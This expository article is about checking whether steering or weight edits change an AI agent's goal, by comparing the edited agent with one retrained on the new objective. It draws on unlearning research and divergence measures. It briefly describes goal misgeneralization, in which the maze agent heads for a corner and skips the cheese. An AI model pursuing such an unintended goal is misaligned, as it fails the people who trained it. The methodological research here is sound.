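# Comparing an edited agent with an agent retrained on the new objective

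## Editing an agent's goal and checking the edit against a retrained agent

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Most current agents get their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's choices score well on some task. Researchers who want a trained agent to do something else can train it again, or they can edit it by directly changing some of those numbers or the signals that pass through the network while it runs. Some say such an edit changes the agent's goal, which is a stronger claim than saying it changes the agent's behaviour. One way to check this claim is to train a second agent on the new goal and see whether the edited agent behaves like it.

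Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found eleven channels about halfway through the agent's network that each work as a coarse map of the maze. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, with high values where the cheese is. The researchers set one number in one of these grids, out of 32,768 at that depth, to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese, though some places were hard to steer it towards.

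The edit may have given the agent a new destination. Because the channel tracks cheese, the edit may instead have changed where the agent represents the cheese as being, and left its goal of reaching the cheese intact. Or it may only bias the next few moves in a direction that happens to lead to the right square. Watching the agent reach that square in a handful of mazes doesn't distinguish these explanations. It would help to move the starting point or block the shortest path, and see whether the agent still gets there. But the experimenter then needs to know what an agent with the new goal would do in each altered maze, including the mistakes it would make. A second agent, trained to go to that square, can be run in every altered maze to find out.

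### Policies, objectives and ways to change them

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its probability of taking each action a in each situation s, usually written π(a | s). For the maze agent, the situation is a picture of the maze and the actions are moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

A reward is a number that the trainer attaches to what happens at each step. The return adds the rewards up over a whole run, usually with later ones counting for less:

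G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Training searches for a policy with a high average return. The trainer writes down the objective, which consists of a reward and the instruction to collect as much of it as possible. The agent's goal is whatever end its behaviour serves across situations, including ones it never met in training, and it can differ from the objective. The maze agent's objective was to reach the cheese, but when Mini and colleagues put the cheese outside the top-right corner, the agent sometimes walked past it to that corner. This is called goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal that agreed with the intended one during training.

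A network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed while the agent runs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers that it computes afresh for each input. Activation steering alters the activations and leaves the weights as they are. In the commonest version the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers v, a steering vector, to the activations h at some layer, multiplied by a strength α:

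h ← h + αv.

Take the vector away and the original agent is back. The maze edit was cruder still, since it overwrote a single activation.

A weight edit changes an agent's weights directly. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes experiments on an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The researcher copied small sets of weights into the agent from versions of it that had trained on other rewards, such as a reward for killing cows.

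Fine-tuning and training from scratch are two ways to retrain an agent on a new reward. Fine-tuning continues training from the network's current weights. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so nothing the old agent learned carries over.

Editing and training are not sharply distinct. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) build a steering vector from the same kind of signal that fine-tuning uses. They let the agent act, score its runs under the new reward, and compute the shift in activations that would have made each action more likely. They then average those shifts, giving more weight to actions that led to high returns. The agent's weights stay fixed, but the vector comes from optimising the new objective, and they place their method between steering and fine-tuning.

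### The reference-policy test

The check involves three agents. The original agent is the trained agent before any edit. The edited agent is the original agent with its activations or weights changed so that it pursues a new objective, called the target objective. The retrained agent has learned the target objective through training. It serves as the reference agent, and its policy is the reference policy.

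The edited agent passes the reference-policy test if it behaves like the reference agent within a stated tolerance. To make that exact, one needs a divergence D, a number that says how far apart two probability distributions are and that is zero when they are the same. The test then asks whether

average over situations s of D( π_edited(· | s), π_reference(· | s) ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. For the maze agent this would mean picking a square, training a second network with a reward for reaching that square, and comparing the two agents' move probabilities position by position in fresh mazes. The original agent stays in the picture because it shows how far the edit had to go. If the chosen square lies in the top-right corner, the original already behaves a good deal like the retrained agent, and a small difference after the edit is no great achievement.

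Passing the test supports a claim about goals only by way of an argument, which runs as follows.

1. The retrained agent has the target goal.
2. The edited agent acts like the retrained agent in the situations tested.
3. Agents that act alike in those situations share a goal.

Therefore the edited agent has the target goal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt one of them. Only the second premise is a measurement. The first assumes that training worked as intended, which was not the case for the maze agent. If that agent had been the reference for "go to the cheese", an edited agent that matched it perfectly would also have had the habit of heading for the corner. The third assumes that behaviour settles the matter, but Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give evidence that a steered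 language model can reach the same answers by a different internal process.

The second and third premises both depend on which situations are tested. With a narrow set of mazes, the second premise is easy to satisfy, but the third is hard to believe because agents with quite different goals can agree on a few easy cases. Testing a wider set makes the third premise more plausible but the second harder to satisfy.

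A failed test doesn't prove that the edited agent lacks the target goal. The agent might have the goal but pursue it clumsily. Or the gap between the edited and retrained agents may be no larger than the seed spread, the difference between agents trained the same way from different random starting points.

### Retargeting the search

The idea comes partly from a proposal about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that good enough tools for reading a network's internals would let designers set its goal directly. He called this strategy "Just Retarget the Search".

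The proposal assumes that the trained system contains an internal concept of whatever the designers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the system contains a general-purpose search process, which can work out how to reach any of many goals. The designers would find both and rewire the search process to aim at the concept. The main advantage Wentworth claimed was that this removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained on one objective ends up pursuing another. Choosing the right target would remain as hard as before, and he did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

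His post describes an edit but gives no test of whether it worked. It does imply that if a trained agent is a general search process plus a goal, swapping the goal should produce an agent similar to one trained on the new goal.

Commenters on Wentworth's post gave reasons to expect otherwise. One pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with many specialised shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but the shortcuts would still be about winning, and the table of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good shortcuts for pawns would probably take a separate learning process. Wentworth, replying to another commenter with a similar worry, said that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For instance, straight-line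 distance, ignoring the walls, is a useful guide for finding a route between any two points in a maze.

Comparing an edited agent with a retrained one bears directly on this dispute, because only the retrained agent has had the chance to learn shortcuts for the new goal. If the Stockfish commenter is right, the edited agent should fall furthest behind where the new goal requires new skills. The Craftax experiments, inspired by Wentworth's post, revealed small sets of weights tied to particular goals, closer to reflexes than to a planner that could pursue any goal. They covered one agent with about five million weights, so they are weak evidence about what larger systems contain.

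### The retrained model in machine unlearning

Comparing an altered model with a retrained one is a practice that comes from machine unlearning, the removal of particular training data's influence from a trained model. A user may want personal records removed, or an operator may discover that an attacker planted false examples. The obvious remedy is to delete the data and train again, but Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, found that this took more than a day for one detector of malicious JavaScript. Their faster method took under a second, and they needed a way to check whether it had removed the data's influence.

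Cao and Yang called their measure completeness, which is the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned system and the retrained system give the same prediction. If the retrained system gets an input wrong, the unlearned system should get it wrong too. Because training often involves chance, the same data can yield different models, so Cao and Yang counted unlearning as complete if the result agreed with any one of the possible retrained systems.

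Recent work on machine unlearning still uses the retrained model as its standard. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition with more than 1,100 teams, which scored entries on how closely the unlearned models resembled retrained ones and how accurate they remained. The original, unlearned and retrained models in that competition correspond to the original, edited and retrained agents above. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use "retrain equivalence" for the requirement that an altered model behave like one retrained from scratch without the removed data. They argue that methods which look only at the data to forget cannot in general meet this requirement when a model has trained in several stages. Even so, *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines the task by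 closeness to the retrained model.

The competition also suggests why an edit can be useful even if checking it requires retraining. The organisers trained many reference models to score the entries, but each entry had to run in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining took. If a method matches retraining in tests like these, there is some reason to trust it where retraining for comparison isn't practical.

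Retraining is a weaker standard for editing goals than for unlearning data. In unlearning, the retrained model is correct by definition because it never saw the deleted records, and nobody has to establish what its goal is. Retraining an agent on a new objective doesn't guarantee that the agent has the intended goal, so a claim about goals needs the first and third premises, which unlearning can mostly do without.

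Unlearning research on agents has not always used a retrained agent as the standard. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) instead treats an agent as having forgotten an environment when it performs worse there, on the grounds that sequential decisions and dynamic learning set agents apart. This test can disagree with a comparison to a retrained agent, since an agent that never trained in an environment may still perform well in it.

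### How often researchers make the comparison

Researchers seem to compare steered models with retrained ones only rarely. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, survey steering as one of several ways to adapt language models. They say existing work mainly compares steering methods with one another or with prompting (changing the model's instructions), with "limited comparison to fine-tuning". They describe their paper as a conceptual argument and not a systematic review, so this is an informed judgement, not a count.

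Studies that test edited and fine-tuned agents side by side often compare them only indirectly. Poupart and colleagues tested their steering method in a small grid with two routes to the same destination and a new reward for taking the upper one. They tuned steering and fine-tuning to depart from the original policy by about the same amount. The steered agent took the upper route with probability 0.80 and the fine-tuned agent with probability 0.83. These results don't measure the distance between the two new policies, which could be far apart even though they are about equally far from the original.

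Other checks don't compare the edited agent with a retrained one. In one set of experiments in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), a second language model reads the edited model's output and labels whether the edited model followed the intended sub-goal, its original sub-goal, a mix of the two or neither. This takes fewer resources than retraining an agent, but it only tests whether the output looks redirected.

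No paper seems to run the reference-policy test in exactly the form given above, with a retrained agent as the standard and a conclusion about goals. The Craftax experiments come close, since they compare the edited agent's return with the fine-tuned agent's. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, also comes close. It starts from a reward-trained model, fits steering vectors to it, and measures how much of the reward gain those vectors reproduce.

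## Building the reference agent

Suppose the target objective for the maze agent is to reach the bottom-left square. A researcher can produce the reference agent by training a new agent from scratch or by fine-tuning the original one, and the two choices test different things about the edit.

### From scratch or fine-tuned

The edited agent shows no trace of cheese-seeking in the mazes tested if it matches an agent trained from scratch. But an agent trained from scratch also learns its own navigation habits. It may prefer different routes from the original agent or get stuck at different kinds of junction, and these habits count as differences even though they have nothing to do with the goal.

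A fine-tuned agent starts with the original agent's skills and quirks. If the original hesitates at four-way junctions, the edited and fine-tuned agents probably both do too, so the remaining differences are easier to trace to the goal. But fine-tuning can also leave parts of the old goal in place, because it mainly changes behaviour that the new reward discourages. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) describes the same problem in unlearning. Once a neural network has learned a set of examples, further training on the remaining examples barely changes its predictions on that set, so it doesn't become similar to a network that never saw them. If the edited and fine-tuned maze agents both still drift towards the top-right corner, comparing them won't reveal the fault.

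If the edited agent matches a fine-tuned agent, that supports the claim that the edit had the same effect on this agent as more training would have had. Matching an agent trained from scratch supports the stronger claim that the edited agent behaves as if it had never had the old objective. Other standards are legitimate too. In unlearning, Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary", since any useful model that never depended on the deleted data would do, including one trained by a different algorithm.

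### What to match

Ideally, the reference agent differs from the edited agent only in how it acquired the new objective. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, come close to this control when they compare two fine-tuned language models. Both models started from the same weights and went through the same fine-tuning procedure on the same task, which was to recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer from earlier choices. One learned to copy an ideal reasoner's recommendations and the other learned from the user's true choices, so any systematic difference between them comes from the training signal.

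A reference trained from scratch needs the same architecture as the original agent, since a larger network might play better whatever its goal. It must also be trained in the same kinds of environment. If the original trained in small mazes and the reference in large ones, the reference will have practised detours that the edited agent never encountered.

Training budgets are harder to equalise because a fine-tuned agent has had more training than the edited agent, and extra training can change behaviour by itself. A useful control is to give a copy of the original agent the same amount of extra training on the old reward and measure how much its behaviour changes.

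A fair comparison needs more than equal budgets. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) compares a steered robot policy with a retrained one, giving each 1,000 practice episodes. The steered policy succeeded at the task more often. But its training maximised the return, whereas the retraining method collected successful attempts and, after every 250 episodes, trained a new policy to imitate them. The methods differed in what they learned from as well as in whether the base policy stayed frozen, so the result doesn't show how steering compares with retraining on the same objective.

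### A reference that is too skilled

A difference in competence between the two agents can reverse the result of the comparison. Suppose that at every position in a maze, one move leads towards the target square. The reference agent makes that move with probability 0.99. The edited agent has the right goal but is less competent, and makes it with probability 0.70, so the two probabilities differ by 0.29 at every position.

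Suppose another agent is as skilled as the reference but heads for the wrong square. In 80 percent of positions, the same move is best for both squares, and the two agents match exactly. In the other 20 percent, this agent makes the reference's preferred move with probability 0.01, a gap of 0.98. Its average gap is 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.20, which is smaller than the average gap for the agent with the right goal.

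The original agent's competence at its own objective is a safer guide to when to stop training the reference than the edited agent's return on the new reward. The edited agent's return may be low because the edit failed, and a half-trained reference that scores equally badly would hide this. If the original reached the cheese in 90 percent of mazes, the researcher can train the reference until it reaches its target square in about 90 percent. This works only if the two tasks are about equally hard.

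It also helps to look separately at positions where the two goals call for different moves. In those positions, the clumsy agent still makes the right move 70 percent of the time, while the agent with the wrong goal almost never does.

### Why one reference agent is not enough

Because of the seed spread, a comparison with a single reference agent can mislead. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error in predicting a retrained model's output into two parts. If f is the output, which varies with the seed, and f̂ is the prediction, then

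average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average f)² + average of (f − average f)².

The last term is the variance between seeds, and no prediction can remove it. The same arithmetic applies when the edited agent's output replaces f̂. Even an edited agent that behaves exactly like the average retrained agent will differ from any single one, and a researcher with only one reference agent can't tell whether the difference comes from the seed or from a failed edit.

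The two-route grid results show how much this can matter. In one comparison by Poupart and colleagues, fine-tuned agents took the upper route with probability 0.86 ± 0.13 and steered agents with probability 0.82 ± 0.07, a gap well inside the spread. When they fitted both methods to a single demonstration of each route, the order reversed, with 0.78 for fine-tuning and 0.82 for steering. The choice of original agent also matters. In their chess experiments, the best alternative to steering changed with the original agent's skill level.

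How many seeds a researcher can run depends on the size of the network. Georgiev and colleagues used 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models in each comparison, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

### Computing the reference policy or supplying the goal

In a small environment with known rules, a researcher can compute the best policy without training anything. The usual method is dynamic programming, which *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes as two alternating steps. The first computes Q(s, a), the average return from taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy. The second changes the policy to take the action with the highest Q in each situation. Repeating these steps leads to an optimal policy under suitable conditions.

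An optimal policy serves the target objective by definition, so there is no doubt about whether training gave the reference the right goal. But it is also perfectly skilled, so the competence problem is at its worst. And where two routes are equally short, it may always take one while the edited agent takes the other. A softened policy eases both problems. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so equally good actions are equally likely, and a smaller β allows more mistakes. Tsvilodub and colleagues make a similar adjustment to their ideal reasoner, because their language models concentrate more probability on one option than the ideal reasoner does.

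Some agents take their goal as an input. Barreto and colleagues trained one to control a simulated robot arm, giving it the coordinates of the place to reach. Changing the coordinates gives a reference for a new destination with no further training, much as moving the cheese does for the maze agent. If the researcher edits the same network, the edited agent and its reference also share all their skills. This substitute for retraining assumes that the agent has learned to handle goals like the target one, and that the target goal fits the input. An agent that takes coordinates, for example, can't be given the goal "move as slowly as possible".

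### Successor features

Successor features allow an agent to re-plan when the new reward is a weighted sum of known features. Barreto and colleagues write the reward for each step as

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …,

where φ lists the features of the step and w says how much each is worth. The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the totals of each feature that it can expect to collect after taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected return is then

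Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

For example, suppose a policy collects two apples and one stone on average. If apples are worth 1 and stones −1, the policy's value is 1. If we swap what apples and stones are worth, its value becomes −1, which we can calculate without running the policy again.

To act on a new reward, the agent evaluates a library of policies that it learned for earlier rewards and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the optimal return is at most

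2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest earlier w + ε),

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list and ε is the error in the estimated values. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 20, so the guarantee means little unless the agent has already trained on a very similar reward.

Newer systems called behavioural foundation models learn the features themselves, along with a policy for each set of weights. Given a new reward, they use linear regression to find the weights that fit it best. In theory, the matching policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, but otherwise the regression loses part of the objective. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that regression favours common situations, so it can misjudge rare ones with high reward. They instead chose weights that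 rank high-reward situations above low-reward ones, which raised success on one maze task from 77.5 to 88.8 percent.

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) improved performance by 10 to 40 percent in a few tens of practice episodes by searching for a better policy among those the system had already learned. A reference taken straight from the regression may therefore be less skilled than the edited agent, so a short search seems worth the extra episodes.

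### Predicting the retrained model from its data

A datamodel predicts what a model would output if it had trained on different data. To fit one, Georgiev and colleagues train many models on random subsets of the data and use regression to estimate β_i(x), the effect of including training example i on the output for input x. The predicted output after removing a set F of examples is

current output for x − sum of β_i(x) over the examples in F.

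Datamodel matching fine-tunes the original model to match datamodels' predictions of what a retrained model would output. The resulting models came close to fully retrained ones on KLoM, a measure of the distance between the two sets of outputs. But fitting the datamodels took between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models, so the method saves work only for someone who needs many references from the same data.

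Ilyas and Engstrom avoid most of that computation by calculating how a model's output would respond to small changes in the weight of each training example, working back through the whole training run. They fix the seed, so they predict how one specific model would turn out. When they removed a random 1 percent of an image classifier's data, their predictions correlated at 0.96 with the true results, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on this method to make predictions for many test inputs at once.

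These methods predict the effect of changing the data, but researchers usually specify a new objective by changing the reward. The methods suit agents that learn by imitating a fixed set of demonstrations, where a researcher can express some new objectives by giving certain demonstrations more weight. *GUILD* (2026) uses the MAGIC method in this setting to estimate how each demonstration affects the final policy.

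Retrained agents are harder to predict when they learn from their own actions. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, considers an agent that acts, learns from the reward and acts again. If it hadn't learned from the first reward, it might have chosen a different second action and so collected different data. Rege proves that replaying the recorded data through the altered agent can't in general recover what would have happened, and gives an example in which the replayed effect and the true effect have opposite signs. Prediction is possible in special cases, such as when the agent influences its future data only through known action probabilities. *RL-IF* (2026) follows the influence of data across several rounds of training, where earlier methods covered only one. For most agents of this kind, there is still no dependable way to predict the retrained agent.

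### An ideal reasoner

When an edit changes what a language model treats as true, the reference can be an ideal reasoner that uses Bayes' rule to assign probabilities from the evidence. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about an invented world, using names and facts from the database Wikidata. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised over 90 percent of the facts.

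Their ideal reasoner works by counting. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer and adds one for each sentence in the corpus, and an answer's probability is its share of the total. For an occupation, it averages over the places where the person may have studied:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school).

The researchers gave the reasoner each new fact as extra evidence, equivalent to either 1,000 sentences or just enough to make the fact at least 95 percent probable. They added the same fact to the language model with a small, restricted weight update, then compared the model with the reasoner.

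The edited model reproduced the new facts every time. But when a new fact should have changed a dependent answer, accuracy on that answer fell from 97 percent to 1 percent, and the average error in the model's probabilities for such answers rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one case, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not infer this.

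The model already fell short of ideal reasoning before any edit, with an error of 0.34, so the edit can't account for all of the later gap. A model retrained with the new facts might have missed the same inferences, but this comparison can't test that. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that other Bayesian models could have served as the standard. Theirs already had information about which kinds of fact depend on which, and it didn't pool evidence from similar schools.

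Later work suggests that how the model is changed matters a good deal. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) found that direct edits failed to implant facts deeply, whereas fine-tuning on generated documents consistent with a fact often succeeded. The original model's training also matters. Tsvilodub and colleagues altered activations to insert a belief about the user's preferences, then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the ideal reasoner's did. Accuracy, with equal weight on cases where the recommendation should and shouldn't change, was 0.77 for the model trained on the ideal reasoner's recommendations and 0.52, close to chance, for the model trained on users' true choices.

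*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares a language model with an ideal Bayesian agent. It fixes the agent's starting beliefs in advance, because the rational conclusion depends on them. It also gives the agent the evidence the model gathered, so that poor reasoning isn't confused with a poor choice of experiments.

### Choosing a reference

1. Write the target objective as a reward, and find situations where the old and new objectives call for different actions.
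2. If the environment is small enough, compute the optimal policy and soften it. Even if a retrained agent will be the main reference, this gives a check on its goal.
3. Otherwise, fine-tune the original agent until it is about as good at the new objective as the original was at the old one. Give a copy of the original the same extra training on the old reward.
4. If the claim is that nothing of the old objective remains, train agents from scratch as well, with the same architecture and environments.
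5. Repeat the training with several seeds and, where possible, several original agents.
6. If retraining costs too much, pick a substitute whose assumptions fit the task, and test it against a few retrained agents in a smaller version of the problem.

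## Measuring how differently two agents behave

Once researchers have a reference agent, they measure how differently the edited agent behaves. Some measures compare the two agents' action probabilities at one position. Others compare the places they visit, their whole routes, their scores, or the goals that would explain what they do. These measures can give different results, because an edited agent may match its reference in score but not in route, or at most positions but not at a few important ones.

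Suppose the target objective is to reach a square near the top of a maze. At a junction where the only moves are up and right, the original agent goes up with probability 0.40, the edited agent with probability 0.80 and the retrained agent with probability 0.90.

### Action probabilities

The simplest way to compare two sets of action probabilities, p and q, is the total variation:

TV(p, q) = ½ × sum over actions a of |p(a) − q(a)|.

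Total variation distance runs from 0, for agents with identical action probabilities, to 1, for agents that never choose the same action. At the junction, the edited agent is 0.10 away from the retrained agent, and the original agent is 0.50 away from it. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) interprets this distance as how often two agents choose different actions when their random draws are matched as well as possible. With that matching, the edited and retrained agents choose different actions at the junction 10 percent of the time.

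Total variation makes no distinction between a change from 0.50 to 0.51 and a change from 0 to 0.01. But an agent that occasionally does something its reference never does may deserve more attention than one that is slightly less decided. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is more sensitive to such cases because it uses ratios of probabilities:

KL(p, q) = sum over actions a of p(a) × ln( p(a)/q(a) ).

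For the retrained and edited agents this gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.037 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). KL(retrained, original) is 0.551 nats. By KL, the edit removed 93 percent of the original agent's distance from the retrained agent, compared with 80 percent by total variation. KL shrinks roughly with the square of a small difference, so such percentages mean little unless the researcher names the measure.

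A small KL guarantees a small total variation, because Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2). *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) extends this to averages over the situations an agent visits. At the junction, the inequality gives an upper limit of 0.14, and the true total variation is 0.10.

KL also depends on the order of the two agents. At the junction, KL(retrained, edited) is 0.037 and KL(edited, retrained) is 0.044. The gap can be much larger. Suppose that at some other junction the retrained agent always goes up, while the edited agent goes up 99 percent of the time. Then KL(retrained, edited) is 0.010, but KL(edited, retrained) is infinite, because the edited agent sometimes makes a move to which the retrained agent gives probability zero.

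KL(retrained, edited) is large when the edited agent rarely does something that the retrained agent often does. KL(edited, retrained) is large when the edited agent does things that the retrained agent would hardly ever do, so it is better for detecting behavior left over from the old goal. For language models, it is also convenient to estimate by sampling text from the edited model and averaging the log of the ratio of the edited model's probability for each token to the retrained model's.

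Near-zero probabilities are enough to make this estimate unstable. In *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains a weaker language model to match a stronger one on text the weaker model generates. They traced the method's instability to tokens to which the stronger model assigns almost no probability, where the log ratio has no lower limit. They therefore compared the weaker model with a mixture of the two models, which gives the log ratio a lower limit.

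The Jensen-Shannon divergence also uses a mixture. If m is the average of p and q, then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever agent comes first and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes it as a common choice for comparing models' predictions, averaged over the test items. However, it is less sensitive to rare actions than KL. In the example where KL is infinite, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.003.

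All three measures belong to one family, the f-divergences. As Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, set out, each has the form

D(p, q) = sum over actions a of q(a) × f( p(a)/q(a) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives KL, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation. Ribero and colleagues found that different choices of f pick up different local differences between distributions, and that no choice was best throughout their experiments.

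### Which situations count

The reference-policy test averages a divergence over situations, so its result depends on how much weight each situation gets. For example, the maze could have a second junction that makes up 1 percent of visits. There the retrained agent again goes up with probability 0.90, but the edited agent goes up with probability 0.10, perhaps because the edit doesn't work in that part of the maze.

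| Distance from the retrained agent | Edited, common junction | Original, common junction | Edited, rare junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| KL(retrained, agent) | 0.037 | 0.551 | 1.76 |
| KL(agent, retrained) | 0.044 | 0.751 | 1.76 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.010 | 0.148 | 0.368 |

At the rare junction, the edited agent nearly always makes the wrong move, and KL(retrained, edited) is 1.76 nats. But the rare junction makes up only 1% of visits, so the weighted average is 0.99 × 0.037 + 0.01 × 1.76, or 0.054 nats. That is about a tenth of the original agent's divergence at the common junction, so a reader who sees only the average would conclude that the edit worked. If the rare junction made up half of the visits, the average would be 0.90 nats.

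The weights usually come from an agent's own runs, and the two agents may not visit the same places. Suppose the retrained agent's visits are split 99 to 1 between the first and second junctions, but the edited agent's mistakes elsewhere lead it to the second junction in 20 percent of its visits. For the same two policies, the average divergence is 0.054 when weighted by the retrained agent's visits and 0.38 when weighted by the edited agent's.

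Comparing the agents in situations the retrained agent visits shows how well the edited agent copies it under normal conditions, while comparing them in situations the edited agent visits shows what happens after the edited agent's own mistakes. Reporting both seems sensible. One can also take the largest divergence over all situations, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (2021) does with total variation. This would reveal the rare junction, but one strange position that neither agent ever reaches can determine the result.

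### Where the agents go

A difference of 0.10 near the start of a maze can send two agents into different halves of it. The same difference at a fork whose branches soon rejoin hardly matters. To capture this, a researcher can compare the agents' state distributions, which record how often each agent visits each situation. One common version gives later steps less weight:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × sum over steps t of γᵗ × P(the agent is in s at step t).

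Total variation measures the distance between the two agents' distributions. If their action probabilities are within a total variation of α in every state, an argument in the appendix of *Trust Region Policy Optimization* implies that their state distributions are at most γα/(1 − γ) apart. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.18.

Two agents can also have identical state distributions even if they never choose the same action. For example, suppose one agent always walks clockwise around a ring-shaped corridor and another always walks anticlockwise, each from a random starting square. Both visit every square equally often. State distributions are hard to compare for language models because the state is the whole text so far, and long texts almost never repeat.

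### Small differences over many steps

Two agents that nearly agree at every step can still produce very different runs. Suppose the total variation between them is at most α in every situation. With their random draws matched as closely as possible, they choose the same action at any step with probability at least 1 − α. They therefore get through T steps without disagreeing with probability at least (1 − α)ᵀ, which means that

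TV(runs of the edited agent, runs of the reference agent) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ ≤ Tα.

The argument comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. For α = 0.02 and 50 steps, the bound is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.64.

Some agents reach this bound. If the reference always follows one route and the edited agent leaves it with probability 0.02 at each of 50 steps, then 64 percent of the edited agent's runs contain something the reference never does. The difference can be far below the bound when both agents act randomly. If one agent goes up with probability 0.50 at each of 50 separate junctions and the other with probability 0.52, the per-step difference is again 0.02, but their runs differ by only about 0.11 because each agent's own randomness hides most of the difference.

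KL is simpler to total over a run. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the logarithms add. The KL between whole runs is therefore the sum of the KL at each step, averaged over the situations the first agent visits. Fifty junctions like the common one would give 50 × 0.037, or about 1.8 nats.

Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded examples, have long studied this accumulation. A copying agent may make few errors in the situations the expert visits, but its first error can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the classic result of Ross and Bagnell from 2010. Up to a constant, the agent's shortfall in return is at most

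R × H × (average error rate per step),

where H is the number of steps and R is the largest possible return. If each step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the bound grows with the square of the length of the run. Ross and Bagnell showed that it can't be improved in general, even for environments with three situations.

How much reward an agent loses through errors depends on whether it can recover from them. Suppose a task has 50 steps worth 1 point each, and the agent has an error rate of 0.02 per step. If an error forfeits only the reward for its own step, the agent loses 1 point on average. If the first error ends all further reward, it loses about 19. An edited agent with this error rate could therefore be nearly perfect or badly flawed.

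Foster and colleagues avoid the squared growth by measuring disagreement over the whole run. One agent acts while the other picks the action it would have taken in each situation, and ρ is the probability that they differ at least once. The gap in return is at most R × ρ. Because ρ is the same whichever agent acts, there is no need to choose a state distribution. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, agents that had learned by copying fell no further behind the expert as the runs grew longer.

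The measure ρ suits agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. The retrained agent chooses with some randomness, so two identical copies choosing independently would differ at a single junction 18 percent of the time, and almost certainly at least once over 50 junctions. For agents like this, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of runs. This distance is zero for identical copies.

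### Comparing whole runs and texts

Often a researcher can collect an agent's outputs but can't see its probabilities, or the set of possible outputs is too large to list. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only samples. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that gives a high value to similar outputs. In the squared form commonly used for testing,

MMD(P, Q) = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q.

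Here P and Q are the two agents' output distributions. If outputs from different agents are as similar as outputs from the same agent, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

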